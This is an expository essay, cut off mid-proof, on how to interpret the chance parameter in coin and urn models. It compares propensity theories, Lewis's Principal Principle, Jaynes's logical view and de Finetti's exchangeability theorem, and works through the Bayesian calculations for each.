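# What the Chance Parameter in Coin and Urn Models Means: Propensity Theorists, de Finetti and Jaynes

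## The coin-tossing model and the puzzle about its parameter

The coin-tossing model is the simplest statistical model of a repeated event with two possible outcomes. It applies to tosses of a coin, draws from an urn when the drawer puts each ball back, and any other sequence of events, called trials, that each end in success or failure. The setup is the coin or urn together with the method of tossing or drawing. The model has one adjustable number, the parameter p, which lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of success on every trial.

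Statisticians seldom know p in advance. Bayesians, who use probability to express uncertainty, put a probability distribution over p and revise it as the results of the trials come in. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but philosophers and statisticians still disagree about what p stands for.

### Tosses with a known p

The model rests on two assumptions. Trials are identically distributed, meaning that the probability of success is the same p on each of them. They are also independent: for someone who knows p, the results of some tosses do not change the probabilities for the others. Independence permits multiplication, so the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability p × p × (1−p). Any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads has probability

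p^k (1−p)^(n−k).

The formula depends on the number of heads and the number of tosses, but not on the order of the results. Seven heads followed by three tails is as probable as any other arrangement of them. There are 120 such arrangements, so the probability of seven heads in ten tosses, in any order, is 120 p^7(1−p)^3. That is about 0.117 if p is 0.5 and about 0.267 if p is 0.7. For k heads in n tosses, the multiplier is the binomial coefficient, n!/(k!(n−k)!), which counts the arrangements and gives the binomial model its name.

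### A distribution over p

So far the reasoning runs from a known p to the probability of data. In practice people have the data and want to reason back. A Bayesian begins with a prior, a density f(p) expressing how probable the various values of p are before any toss. After k heads in n tosses, Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior at each value of p by the probability of the data at that value:

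posterior density of p = constant × f(p) × p^k (1−p)^(n−k),

where the constant makes the total probability equal to 1.

Beta priors make the calculation easy. The Beta(a, b) density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b−1), with a and b positive, and the distribution's mean is a/(a+b). Multiplying the density by p^k(1−p)^(n−k) adds k and n−k to the exponents, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a+k, b+n−k) posterior. The parameters a and b act like counts of heads and tails, to which the observer adds the real counts. When a = b = 1, the density is flat. This is the uniform prior, which gives intervals of p of equal width equal probability.

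Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, and the observer started from the uniform prior. The posterior is Beta(8, 4), whose density, 1320 p^7(1−p)^3, peaks at 0.7. The posterior mean is 0.667, and the probability that p is greater than one half is about 0.89.

The observer may care more about the eleventh toss than about p. The predictive probability is the probability of the next outcome given the outcomes seen so far, averaged over the possible values of p. For heads, this is the average of p itself, weighted by the posterior, so it equals the posterior mean, 8/12 or two thirds. This is slightly below the observed 0.7 because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one head and one tail to the data. With a Beta(10, 10) prior, which is concentrated around one half, the same ten tosses would give 17/30, or about 0.567.

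For someone who does not know p and averages over it, the tosses are no longer independent. Under the uniform prior, the probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2, but the probability of heads on the first two is 1/3 rather than 1/4, because a first head shifts weight towards higher values of p. Without that dependence, nobody could learn from past tosses. Someone certain that p is 0.5, for example, would give heads on the eleventh toss a probability of 0.5 whatever the first ten had been.

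### The rule of succession

The answer 8/12 is a case of a general formula. For whole numbers r and s, the integral of p^r(1−p)^s from 0 to 1 equals r!s!/(r+s+1)!. Under a uniform prior, the predictive probability of another success after k successes in n trials is the integral of p^(k+1)(1−p)^(n−k) divided by the integral of p^k(1−p)^(n−k). Substituting the factorials gives

[(k+1)!(n−k)!/(n+2)!] ÷ [k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!] = (k+1)/(n+2).

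This is the rule of succession. Applied one toss at a time, it gives the probability of a whole sequence. In *The Rule of Succession*, Zabell (1989) calculates the probability of success, failure, success, success as 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. Every other order of three successes and one failure has the same probability. With the failure last, for example, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20.

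The problem behind the rule comes from *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763) by the English minister Thomas Bayes, which his friend Richard Price sent to the Royal Society after Bayes's death. Bayes imagined someone throwing a ball onto a level square table and drawing a line, parallel to one edge, through the point where it stops. The person then throws a second ball n times, and each throw counts as a success if the ball stops on a chosen side of the line. An observer who hears only the number of successes and failures has to judge where the line is. Here p is the distance from the edge to the line, as a fraction of the table's width. The uniform prior is justified because the first ball was equally likely to stop anywhere on the table.

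Bayes then went further and applied the same answer to any event about which we know nothing beforehand. He argued that we have no reason to expect one number of successes in n trials of such an event more than another, and that the table has the same property. Before the first ball is thrown, each count from 0 to n has probability 1/(n+1). In ten tosses, seven heads would therefore be as probable as none.

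Neither Bayes nor Price stated the formula (k+1)/(n+2). Price drew a conclusion about p rather than about the next trial, calculating that after a single success the odds are three to one that p exceeds one half. The rule comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who seems to have worked independently of Bayes. According to Stigler's *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (1986), that memoir was the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, the reasoning from observed events back to their causes. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated in 1902), Laplace stated the rule in words for an unbroken run of successes and applied it to the sunrise. Taking recorded history as five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, he offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again tomorrow. He immediately added that the odds are incomparably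 greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons. Zabell points out that critics who mocked the calculation usually left that sentence out.

The caveat was sensible, because the uniform prior implies more than it seems to. After ten successes in ten trials, it gives a probability of only 1/2 that the next eleven trials will all succeed, and a probability of zero that every future trial will. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, compare it with a prior that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932, which assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that every trial succeeds and spreads the other half uniformly over the values of p. Under Haldane's prior, the probability that the next eleven trials will all succeed is 23/24. The uniform prior is an opinion about p like any other, and judging whether it is reasonable requires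 some idea of what p is.

### The puzzle

A degree of belief is how confident a particular person is in a proposition, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The predictive probability of 8/12 fits this definition, since it is how confident in heads someone would be after starting with the uniform prior and seeing the ten tosses. The prior and the posterior fit it too, as long as p is something a person can be unsure about. But p itself is harder to interpret this way. In the model, p is the probability of heads, so if every probability is a degree of belief, p must be somebody's degree of belief in heads, and the prior must be a belief about that degree of belief.

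The difficulty dates back to at least 1763, when Bayes asked for "the chance that the probability" of an event lies between two limits, then a few lines later defined chance as the same thing as probability. *'Plausibilities of plausibilities'* (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007) describes the resulting notion as redundant, because the values of the parameter are identical to the probabilities of the outcomes, so a distribution over the parameter looks like a probability of a probability.

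Suppose Ann holds a uniform prior over p and has not yet seen a toss. Her confidence in heads is 1/2, yet she gives only a 10% probability to p lying between 0.45 and 0.55. If p were her own degree of belief in heads, she would be almost completely unsure of a number she can state without hesitation. People do misjudge their own minds, but tossing a coin ten times would be an odd way for Ann to find out about hers, and she seems to learn about the coin instead.

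The notation raises the same difficulty. The model uses the probability of heads given that p is 0.7. Whatever follows "given" ought to be a proposition, something true or false that Ann might learn. Her own degree of belief is a poor candidate, so it is unclear what she would be learning. Porta Mana and colleagues add that the question matters in practice, because different interpretations can lead people to different mathematics, and so to different solutions of the same concrete problem, especially in elaborate models such as those of physics.

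### Three readings of p

On one reading, p is a chance, a probability that exists in the world whatever anyone believes. Many who hold this view regard the chance as a propensity, a physical disposition of the setup to produce its outcomes. Charles Sanders Peirce and, later, Karl Popper proposed theories of this kind, and Porta Mana and colleagues find that many statisticians, logicians and physicists distinguish physical from subjective probability. For propensity theorists, the prior is a degree of belief about a propensity, much as one might have a degree of belief about a coin's weight.

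Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who did most to develop probability as degree of belief, thought that p does not refer to anything. Suppose a person's opinions about sequences of heads and tails are exchangeable, meaning that they do not change when the order of the trials is permuted. De Finetti proved that we can then write those opinions as though there were an unknown p with a prior distribution over it. The parameter and its prior are what Porta Mana and colleagues call "mathematical devices", which need no direct interpretation.

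The American physicist E. T. Jaynes used probability to mean plausibility, or how strongly stated information supports a proposition. In the interpretation that goes back to him, p labels hypotheses about the setup. Each hypothesis, if known to be true, would fix the plausibility of heads at some number, and that number can serve as its label. The prior is the plausibility of the hypotheses. Porta Mana and colleagues, who defend a version of this view, call such hypotheses "circumstances" and believe Laplace had essentially the same idea when he wrote of "causes".

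### Why the urn looks easy

The puzzle hardly seems to arise with a real urn, because the calculation involves only uncertainty about what the urn contains and no belief about a belief. Laplace considered an urn holding two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white, so the urn holds either one white ball or two. The two white draws had probability 1/4 if one ball is white and 1 if both are. If these two cases were equally probable at the start, their probabilities are now 1/5 and 4/5. The probability of white on a third draw is therefore 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10.

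A larger urn comes very close to the coin. Let it hold ten balls, with every number of red ones from 0 to 10 equally probable, and let seven of ten draws with replacement come up red. The most probable content is then seven red balls, at 0.29, and the predictive probability of another red is 0.667, which agrees with the coin's 8/12 to three decimal places. But here "p is 0.7" is short for "seven of the ten balls are red", and anyone can settle the matter by tipping the balls out and counting them. (The count gives the probability of red only if the drawing favours no ball over another. A drawer who always takes from the top, in an urn with the red balls at the bottom, would spoil the match.)

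A coin has no such fraction. Counting its two faces would make p one half for every coin, bent or straight. Early writers nevertheless moved from urns and dice to other things with little comment. Price, in his appendix to Bayes, imagined a solid with an unknown number of sides that turns up the same side twice running. He concluded that it probably has more sides of that sort than of all others or, "which comes to the same", that something in its constitution disposes it to turn that side most often. Price thus treated a count of sides as equivalent to a physical disposition, which is closer to a propensity. Laplace similarly wrote that a run with more heads than tails leads us to suspect "a secret cause" in the coin.

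Zabell traces the habit back to James Bernoulli, who tried to treat weather and disease as if they too consisted of equally possible cases. This imagined store of cases later became known as the urn of nature. George Boole objected in 1854 that the rule of succession is valid only where the comparison with an urn is apt. For a coin that lands heads seven times in ten, the comparison would require something that corresponds to the seven red balls, but weighing or measuring the coin doesn't produce such a fraction.

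## The parameter as a physical chance

Propensity theorists hold that p measures a disposition of the setup, which would explain why inspecting the coin does not reveal p. Fragility, for example, is a disposition to break when dropped, and a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Similarly, a setup might have a disposition of strength 0.7 to produce heads even if nobody ever tosses the coin.

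### What has the propensity

Karl Popper at first identified the probability of heads with the proportion of heads in a very long sequence of tosses. Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, explains why he changed his mind. Suppose a loaded die shows a six a quarter of the time, and someone inserts two or three throws of a fair die into a long sequence of throws with the loaded one. As members of that sequence, the fair throws would have a 1/4 probability of showing a six, but the right value is plainly 1/6. A frequency theorist can reply that a proper sequence contains only throws made under the same conditions. But then the conditions determine the probability, and Popper thinks anyone who accepts this has already accepted propensities.

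Popper attributed the propensity to the whole experimental arrangement, which for a coin includes the method of tossing. He regarded propensities as physically real, in the way forces may be, and observed frequencies as their effects. He held that a single toss has a probability because it represents a "virtual" sequence, the one that would result if somebody kept repeating the conditions.

Other propensity theorists put the disposition elsewhere. In *The Matter of Chance*, Mellor (1971) identifies the propensity with the coin's bias and assigns the chance to the toss, which displays that bias. In a note in Popper's book, the editor objects that a new therapy may greatly reduce a sick person's risk of dying, so the risk cannot belong to the person alone. Likewise, a coin might have one p when tossed and another when spun on a table. Mauricio Suárez stays neutral by using Ian Hacking's term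 "chance setup" for whatever has the propensity. Hacking meant a device or part of the world on which people can conduct trials, each with one of several possible results.

Donald Gillies, in *Varieties of propensity* (2000), divides propensity theories into long-run and single-case versions. In a long-run theory, which Gillies defends, repeatable conditions have a propensity to produce certain frequencies over many repetitions. In a single-case theory, the setup has a propensity to produce heads on this particular toss. If someone tosses a coin once, melts it down, and says that p was 0.7, a single-case theorist takes this to be the strength of the setup's tendency to produce heads on that toss, while a long-run theorist takes it to mean that about 70% of tosses would have landed heads if the tossing had continued.

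The long-run version ties p closely to something observable, perhaps too closely. A coin with a p of 0.7 can land tails a hundred times in a row, although this is extremely improbable. If a propensity of 0.7 means that the frequency would certainly approach 0.7, the definition implies more than the model does. If it means only that the frequency would probably approach 0.7, the definition relies on a further probability that still needs explaining. Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, objects that long-run theorists assume a link between chance and frequency that is not itself probabilistic.

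### From chances to degrees of belief

A chance is not a degree of belief, so a Bayesian who believes in chances needs a rule connecting the two. The American philosopher David Lewis supplied the best-known one in 1980 and called it the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable person's degrees of belief before any evidence comes in, let A be a proposition such as "the next toss lands heads", and let E be some evidence. The principle, which *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) states in nearly this form, is

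C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x,

provided that E is admissible and that C gives the condition after the bar a probability above zero. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on the chance of A. The results of earlier tosses are normally admissible. A reliable witness's report of how the toss in question came out is not, and someone who hears that report should stop relying on the chance.

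The principle turns a hypothesis about chances into probabilities for data. Take the hypothesis that the chance of heads is p on every toss, whatever happened on the tosses before. Given this hypothesis, the degree of belief in heads on the first toss should be p. That first head is admissible evidence about the second toss, so the degree of belief in a second head, given the hypothesis and the first head, is still p. By the same reasoning, the degree of belief in tails on the third toss is 1−p. Multiplying the three gives

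C(HHT | the chance is p) = p × p × (1−p) = p²(1−p).

In the middle step, the chance screens off earlier tosses from later ones, meaning that for someone who already knows the chance, the earlier results don't change the probability of the later ones. This requires the setup to stay the same, which Popper makes part of what it means to repeat an experiment. If a meter's needle sticks because nobody has oiled it, a second reading is not a repetition of the first.

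A person who does not know the chance averages over the hypotheses. If hypothesis i puts the chance at p_i and has probability w_i, then

C(HHT) = the sum over i of w_i p_i²(1−p_i).

The order of the results does not affect their probability under any of the hypotheses, so it does not affect the average either, and the resulting degrees of belief are exchangeable. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7 and considers the two equally probable. HHT has probability 0.063 if the chance is 0.3 and 0.147 if it is 0.7, so her degree of belief in HHT is the average, 0.105, and the same is true of HTH and THH. With a uniform prior over all values of p, each order would have probability 1/12.

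Ann can now update her beliefs from the tosses. After she sees HHT, her probability that the chance of heads is 0.7 rather than 0.3 is 0.147/(0.147 + 0.063) = 0.7. Her degree of belief in heads on the fourth toss rises from 0.5 to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while the chance itself does not change. Ann's prior is about the coin and how it is tossed, which resolves the puzzle about having beliefs about one's own beliefs.

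(The derivation goes from chances to exchangeable beliefs. De Finetti's theorem goes in the opposite direction and does not mention chances.)

The statisticians Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, ask when a run of successful tests should be enough to certify a product such as a drug or a piece of software. They read p as a propensity in Popper's sense and put a personal prior over it, though they concede that nobody can observe a propensity or settle a bet on its value. The prior is still useful because it leads to probabilities for outcomes, and people can settle bets on those.

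### Chances as a summary of events

The Principal Principle is plausible, but the idea of a physical disposition does not explain why degrees of belief ought to match the disposition's strength. Mellor defines chances through the degrees of belief that someone who knew them would have. This makes the match true by definition, but leaves open whether anything physical fits the definition.

Lewis, who did not believe in propensities, thought that chances depend on the whole pattern of events in the world's history, past and future. They are the probabilities in the system of laws that describes this pattern with the best balance of simplicity, informativeness and fit. If about half of all coin tosses land heads, in no particular order, then "each toss has a chance of one half of landing heads" is a short and accurate summary.

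On this view, part of the principle has an obvious rationale. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that someone who knows that the best theory gives heads a value of 0.5 may infer that about half of all tosses land heads, which is a reason to expect heads on the next toss with confidence 0.5. He adds that this argument does not establish the full principle. Some chance events have few duplicates, so there may be no large class of cases whose frequency could guide belief. Knowing a frequency also does not make past results irrelevant the way knowing a chance is supposed to.

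A worse problem is that Lewis's chances contradict his Principal Principle. Suppose people only ever toss a coin four times and, for simplicity, that the chance of heads is the proportion of those tosses that land heads. If the chance is one half, four independent tosses all land heads with probability 1/16, so by the principle our degree of belief in four heads, given that chance, should be 1/16. But if all four tosses landed heads, the chance would be 1. Four heads is therefore incompatible with a chance of one half, so our degree of belief in four heads, given that chance, should be 0.

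The same problem arises in larger worlds, because the chances allow futures that would have made the chances different. *The New Principle*, a set of seminar notes, gives a related argument that the same history could occur whether the chance of heads were 1/2 or 1/3, so the history does not determine the chance, although Lewis needs it to. The argument assumes that the chances have no chance of being other than they are. This seems natural for a propensity, but a follower of Lewis has to reject it.

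According to *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability*, the problem seemed nearly fatal until Lewis, Michael Thau and Ned Hall solved it in 1994 by amending the principle. Under their New Principle, given that a probability function P describes the chances, our degree of belief in A should equal P's probability for A conditional on P describing the chances. In the four-toss world, a chance of one half means exactly two heads, so four heads gets probability 0 and each of the six sequences with two heads gets 1/6 instead of 1/16.

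The amendment removes the contradiction but slightly alters the coin model. Given a chance of one half and a head on the first toss, the probability of a second head is now 1/3, because only one of the remaining three tosses is a head. The tosses behave like draws without replacement from an urn with two red and two white balls. They are still exchangeable, but even when the chance is given, earlier results carry some information about later ones. In a world with a million tosses, the probability would be 499,999/999,999, which is almost exactly one half. Propensity theorists avoid even this small change, because they hold that a setup with a propensity of one half could still produce four heads in four tosses.

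### Do chances explain stable frequencies?

If two people each toss a similar coin 10,000 times, their proportions of heads will probably agree to within a percentage point or two. The main argument for physical chances is that they explain this stability. If the chance of heads is one half and the tosses are independent, the proportion of heads will fall between 0.49 and 0.51 with a probability of about 95%. Someone whose degree of belief in heads was one half on every toss, whatever the earlier results, would calculate the same 95%, but a belief does not affect where the coin lands. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, concludes that subjective probability explains nothing. Ten tosses of a fair coin include at least one tail with probability 0.999, and he holds that the coin's fairness, a disposition, explains this high chance.

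Popper adds that gamblers on horse races try to find out about the horses, not about their own beliefs. He also thinks that people who describe learning as a gradual improvement in their degrees of belief unknowingly assume an objective probability. He argues that if repeated throws of a die bring those degrees closer to a true value, that value must be the objective probability.

De Finetti and Jaynes were not convinced by the propensity account. Explaining a run of 70% heads by a propensity of 0.7 to land heads seems much like the would-be doctor's explanation in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only restates that opium puts people to sleep. The resemblance is particularly strong if the run is our only reason for believing in the propensity. In the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974), de Finetti classed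 the belief in objective probabilities with superstitions about fairies and witches.

Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, also compared talk of propensities, and of "random" processes generally, to the way early people, ignorant of what causes the weather, invented gods to control it. He thought both commit the "mind projection fallacy", the mistake of treating something in one's own mind as a feature of the world. In one form, people take what they have imagined for a real property of nature. In the other, they take their own ignorance as proof that nature is undetermined. For example, someone could write a hundred different computer programs, each following a fixed rule, whose output had the same long-run frequencies as a supposedly random process and no visible correlations. An experimenter who saw only the output would have almost no hope of finding the rule, and might conclude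 that there was none.

Popper had anticipated the charge that "propensity" is only a new word. He answered that one could have made the same complaint about forces. Nobody sees a force, but the idea is useful for explaining accelerations because equations connect it to things we can observe. Physicists can calculate the gravitational force on a planet from masses and distances, then predict an acceleration they have not yet measured. A good answer to the charge would need a similar way to calculate propensities, but for an ordinary coin we usually estimate p from the tosses themselves.

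According to *Review of D. H. Mellor, The Matter of Chance*, Mellor relies on the principle, which he calls connectivity, that two physical systems can never differ in only one property. Two coins with different biases must therefore also differ in something else, such as shape or the distribution of weight. If so, a claim that their biases differ is about more than frequencies, because it implies some other difference between the coins. Even without connectivity, a propensity of 0.7 that is the same on every toss implies more than the overall proportion of heads. For example, about 49% of successive pairs should be two heads, and a coin that alternated between long blocks of heads and tails would fail that test.

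This partly answers the objection. Jaynes praised scientists who imagine hypotheses about nature and then test them, and Popper described propensities as hypotheses of this kind, so merely proposing one cannot be a fallacy. But if uneven weight explains why a coin favours heads, de Finetti and Jaynes can say that the explanation lies in the weight and the mechanics of tossing, and that "propensity" is a name for their combined effect. The case for propensities is strongest where no deeper mechanism underlies the chance, as many physicists believe of radioactive decay. Whether a tossed coin is like a decaying atom in this respect is a question of physics.

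### Reasoning from later events to earlier ones

Dispositions work forwards in time. Exposure to an infected person may give someone a propensity to catch influenza, but catching influenza doesn't give anyone a propensity to have been exposed last week. Probabilities work in both directions, since Bayes's theorem turns the probability of illness given exposure into the probability of exposure given illness. In 1985 the philosopher Paul Humphreys derived a contradiction from this difference. He restates the argument in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*.

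His example is a source that may emit a photon towards a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. Suppose that, at the start, the propensity for a photon to reach the mirror is 0.8, and that a photon which reaches it has a propensity of 0.5 to pass through. (Humphreys uses letters; any values strictly between 0 and 1 would do.) A photon that never reaches the mirror cannot pass through it. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is

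(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) = 1.

But the photon passes through the mirror after reaching it, and Humphreys assumes that a later event does not affect the propensity for an earlier one. On that assumption, the propensity to reach the mirror, given that the photon passed through, is still 0.8. It cannot be both 0.8 and 1, so Humphreys concludes that propensities do not obey the standard probability calculus.

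David Miller and Christopher McCurdy reject the assumption. They treat both events as possible outcomes of the setup in its initial state. On their view, the conditional propensity is the setup's propensity to produce a photon that reaches the mirror, given that it goes on to produce one that passes through. This propensity is 1 because a photon cannot pass through the mirror without reaching it. Humphreys replies that this account preserves the probability calculus but gives up too much, because a conditional propensity becomes a ratio of two ordinary propensities and no longer describes how one event disposes another to happen.

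Gillies, who defends a long-run propensity theory, answers with an example of two machines that make frisbees. One makes 800 a day, of which 1% are defective, and the other makes 200, of which 2% are defective. Of the 12 defective frisbees, 8 come from the first machine. It sounds odd to say that a defective frisbee has a propensity of 2/3 to have come from the first machine, since the frisbee already exists. Gillies takes this to mean that if someone picked a frisbee every day and counted only the days on which it was defective, about two thirds of those frisbees would come from the first machine. Humphreys accepts that this value is objective but complains that it is just a frequency within a chosen class, and propensities were meant to replace such frequencies.

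A more radical response is to stop identifying propensities with probabilities. Suárez (2014), in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, argues that this identification leaves even Gillies's theory open to a version of the paradox. In his own account, a propensity is a property of the setup that manifests in chances, which are distinct from observed frequencies.

Humphreys's paradox is only a weak objection to reading p as a propensity. A Bayesian who reads p this way needs propensities only to get from the setup to the tosses, and uses degrees of belief to infer p from the tosses. When Ann sees HHT and raises her probability that the chance of heads is 0.7, she is not saying that the tosses had a propensity to bias the coin. And if p is known, the tosses are independent, so the probability of heads on the first toss given heads on the second is p, as Humphreys's assumption requires.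 The paradox does show that not every probability in a Bayesian calculation can be a propensity.

Jaynes reached a similar result with a calculation about counts, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter. Suppose that clicks arrive at an average rate of λ per minute and that, for anyone who knows λ, the number in one period is irrelevant to the number in any separate period. The number in t minutes then has a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of n clicks is e^(−λt)(λt)^n/n!. Someone who knows λ can ignore the clicks in the first four minutes when predicting the number in the next six.

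Now suppose that the counter recorded 6 clicks in ten minutes, and we want to know how many came in the first four. The probability of k clicks in the first four minutes and 6−k in the remaining six is the product of two Poisson terms. Dividing it by the probability of 6 clicks in ten minutes gives

[e^(−4λ)(4λ)^k/k!] × [e^(−6λ)(6λ)^(6−k)/(6−k)!] ÷ [e^(−10λ)(10λ)^6/6!].

The exponentials cancel, and so do the powers of λ, since k and 6−k add up to 6. What remains is

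[6!/(k!(6−k)!)] × 0.4^k × 0.6^(6−k),

the binomial distribution for six trials with p equal to 0.4. Each click might as well have landed independently at a random point in the ten minutes. Two clicks in the first four minutes have probability 0.311, and the average is 2.4.

Once we know the total, the probability no longer depends on the rate λ. If we had known for certain that λ was 2 per minute, then before hearing the total we would have expected 8 clicks in the first four minutes and given exactly two a probability of only 0.011. After hearing it, we should give two clicks a probability of 0.311, the same as someone who knows nothing about the rate. Jaynes shows that the answer is also the same when λ is unknown, whatever the prior, because averaging over λ only averages identical values. When we predict later clicks, knowing λ makes the earlier count irrelevant, but when we infer the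 earlier count from the total, λ itself is irrelevant, even though many statisticians would call it the only cause at work.

Coins behave the same way. Given seven heads in ten tosses, the probability that the first toss landed heads is 0.7, even for someone certain the coin is fair.

Jaynes rightly took the example to show that physical and logical dependence are very different, but it is not an argument against chances. Lewis's principle has an exception for this case, because the total is direct evidence about how the clicks fell and is therefore inadmissible. A propensity theorist can accept the whole calculation and still hold that λ is a physical property of the source. Jaynes needs his separate charge of mind projection to deny that.

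### Which conditions fix the chance?

Popper discusses an insurer who wants the probability that a Mr Andrews will survive the next five years. The insurer puts him in a large class defined by age and average good health. But Mr Andrews also belongs to classes defined by his reading habits, his horoscope or whether he eats yogurt, and the proportion of survivors may differ between classes. This is the reference-class problem. It is explicit in frequency theories, because a frequency is always a frequency in some class. Popper sees a similar problem for propensities, since in practice we can speak of a propensity only relative to selected repeatable conditions. Anyone who proposes a value must also conjecture that they have listed the relevant conditions.

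A coin raises the same problem. Its conditions can be described as "tossed by hand" or, more narrowly, as "tossed by hand, heads up, by someone who always flips low." The proportion of heads may differ between the two, and it might be close to 0 or 1 if the description fixed the coin's speed and spin precisely enough. The same toss can fit all of these descriptions. If a propensity is relative to conditions, the toss has several propensities, and somebody has to choose which of them p is.

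Single-case theorists can avoid choosing which conditions determine the chance by including all of them. Miller attributes the propensity to the state of the whole world at a given time, which makes the propensity unique. But nobody can restore that state for a second toss. Each of ten tosses then has its own conditions and possibly its own chance, so we can learn about a single p from the results only if we assume that the ten chances were equal. *The propensity theory* (2007) treats the reference class and Humphreys's paradox as the two main problems for single-case propensities. It proposes to solve both by restating the theory using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation.

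The long-run version fits the coin-tossing model better, because the model assumes one p shared by many tosses that differ in detail. p can be relative to conditions without being subjective. Velocity is relative to a frame of reference but does not depend on anyone's opinion, and the proportion of heads that a given method of tossing would produce may be just as independent of opinion. However, the person who builds the model chooses how to describe the method, usually by picking conditions that they can recognise and repeat, and ignoring differences between tosses that they cannot measure.

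## How exchangeable opinions produce a parameter

Statisticians plainly do something useful when they "estimate an unknown probability", and anyone who denies that chances exist, as Bruno de Finetti did, has to say what it is. He could not say that someone who tosses a coin ten times and then estimates p is measuring a property of the coin, or her own confidence in heads, which she already knows. His answer was a theorem about opinions, which he published in 1930 and put in a philosophical setting in a long 1937 essay, translated into English as "Foresight: Its Logical Laws, Its Subjective Sources".

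In "Foresight", de Finetti complained that the usual description of tosses as "independent events with fixed but unknown probability" is nebulous. If probability is degree of belief, the probability of heads is not unknown to Ann, because she knows her own degree of belief. The tosses are also not independent for her. De Finetti calls events independent when they have no influence on a person's opinion of one another, and Ann's opinion of the eleventh toss depends on the first ten. Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, replies that this definition of independence is clear. He is right, but on that definition the usual description is false for anyone who learns from the tosses.

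De Finetti also disliked the idea that an event can repeat. For him, an event is a single fact, such as whether this coin lands heads on its third toss this afternoon. Ten tosses are ten distinct events that resemble one another, and there is no further event, "heads", that recurs with a probability of its own. Ann has to judge whether the resemblance justifies treating the ten alike.

### Degrees of belief as betting prices

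De Finetti measured degrees of belief by betting. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the next toss lands heads and nothing otherwise. If Ann would be equally willing to buy or sell it at 60p, her degree of belief in heads is 0.6. De Finetti required only that her prices be coherent, meaning that nobody can combine bets at those prices so that she loses whatever happens. If she also paid 50p for a ticket on tails, for example, the two tickets would cost her £1.10 and pay back £1. Coherent prices must obey the ordinary rules of probability.

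In *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, the economist Dale Poirier (2010) describes another method that gives the same number. Ann announces a value a and pays a penalty of (1−a)² if the coin lands heads and a² if it lands tails. If her real degree of belief is 0.6, she expects a penalty of 0.24 from announcing 0.6 and 0.25 from announcing either 0.5 or 0.7, so she does best to be honest. Both methods assume that she values money in proportion to its amount, which is reasonable when the stakes are small.

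Both methods also need an event that somebody can check. Three tosses of the coin are enough to settle a bet on heads, heads, tails, but nobody can settle a bet that p lies between 0.6 and 0.7 if p is supposed to be a hidden chance. De Finetti therefore began with opinions about the tosses and asked what would follow if those opinions had a simple symmetry.

### Opinions that ignore order

The symmetry is exchangeability, which means that the order of the results makes no difference to Ann, so she gives HHT, HTH and THH the same probability. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, so she would normally need 1,023 separate probabilities, with the last one following from the rest. With exchangeability, as Poirier explains, ten numbers are enough: her degrees of belief that the first toss will land heads, that the first two both will, that the first three all will, and so on. The other probabilities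 follow by subtraction, without a parameter. Suppose the first three numbers are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Two heads must be followed by either a head or a tail, so HHT has probability 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and so do HTH and THH. HT has probability 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and subtracting the 1/12 for HTH leaves 1/12 for HTT.

Exchangeable opinions usually allow learning. In this example, Ann's degree of belief in a second head after a first is 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that this dependence does not imply any physical connection between the trials. The first toss gives Ann information about the second without affecting it.

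### The representation theorem

Suppose Ann's opinions are exchangeable for any number of tosses, however large. (For a short sequence that she could not extend in this way, the result may fail.) De Finetti proved that there is then exactly one distribution F over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and k,

probability of a particular sequence with k heads in n tosses = ∫ p^k (1−p)^(n−k) dF(p),

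where the integral runs from 0 to 1. F is the mixing distribution. If it has a density f, the right-hand side is the familiar average of p^k(1−p)^(n−k) weighted by f(p). So Ann's opinions match those of someone who believes that the coin has a fixed chance of heads, does not know its value, and holds the prior F. They also change in the same way as results come in. But Ann never assumed a chance or chose a prior, and F follows from her opinions about the tosses.

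The proof begins with a fixed number of tosses, N. Suppose Ann learned that K of them would land heads, but not which ones. Every arrangement of K heads among the N tosses would be equally probable for her, since each is a rearrangement of the others. Drawing every ball without replacement from an urn of N balls, K of them red, gives the same probabilities. Since Ann does not know K, her opinion is an average over N+1 such urns, one for each possible K, weighted by her degree of belief in that K. Anyone could settle bets on K by tossing the coin N times and counting the heads.

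The second step looks at the first few draws from a large urn. The probability of red, red, black is

K/N × (K−1)/(N−1) × (N−K)/(N−2).

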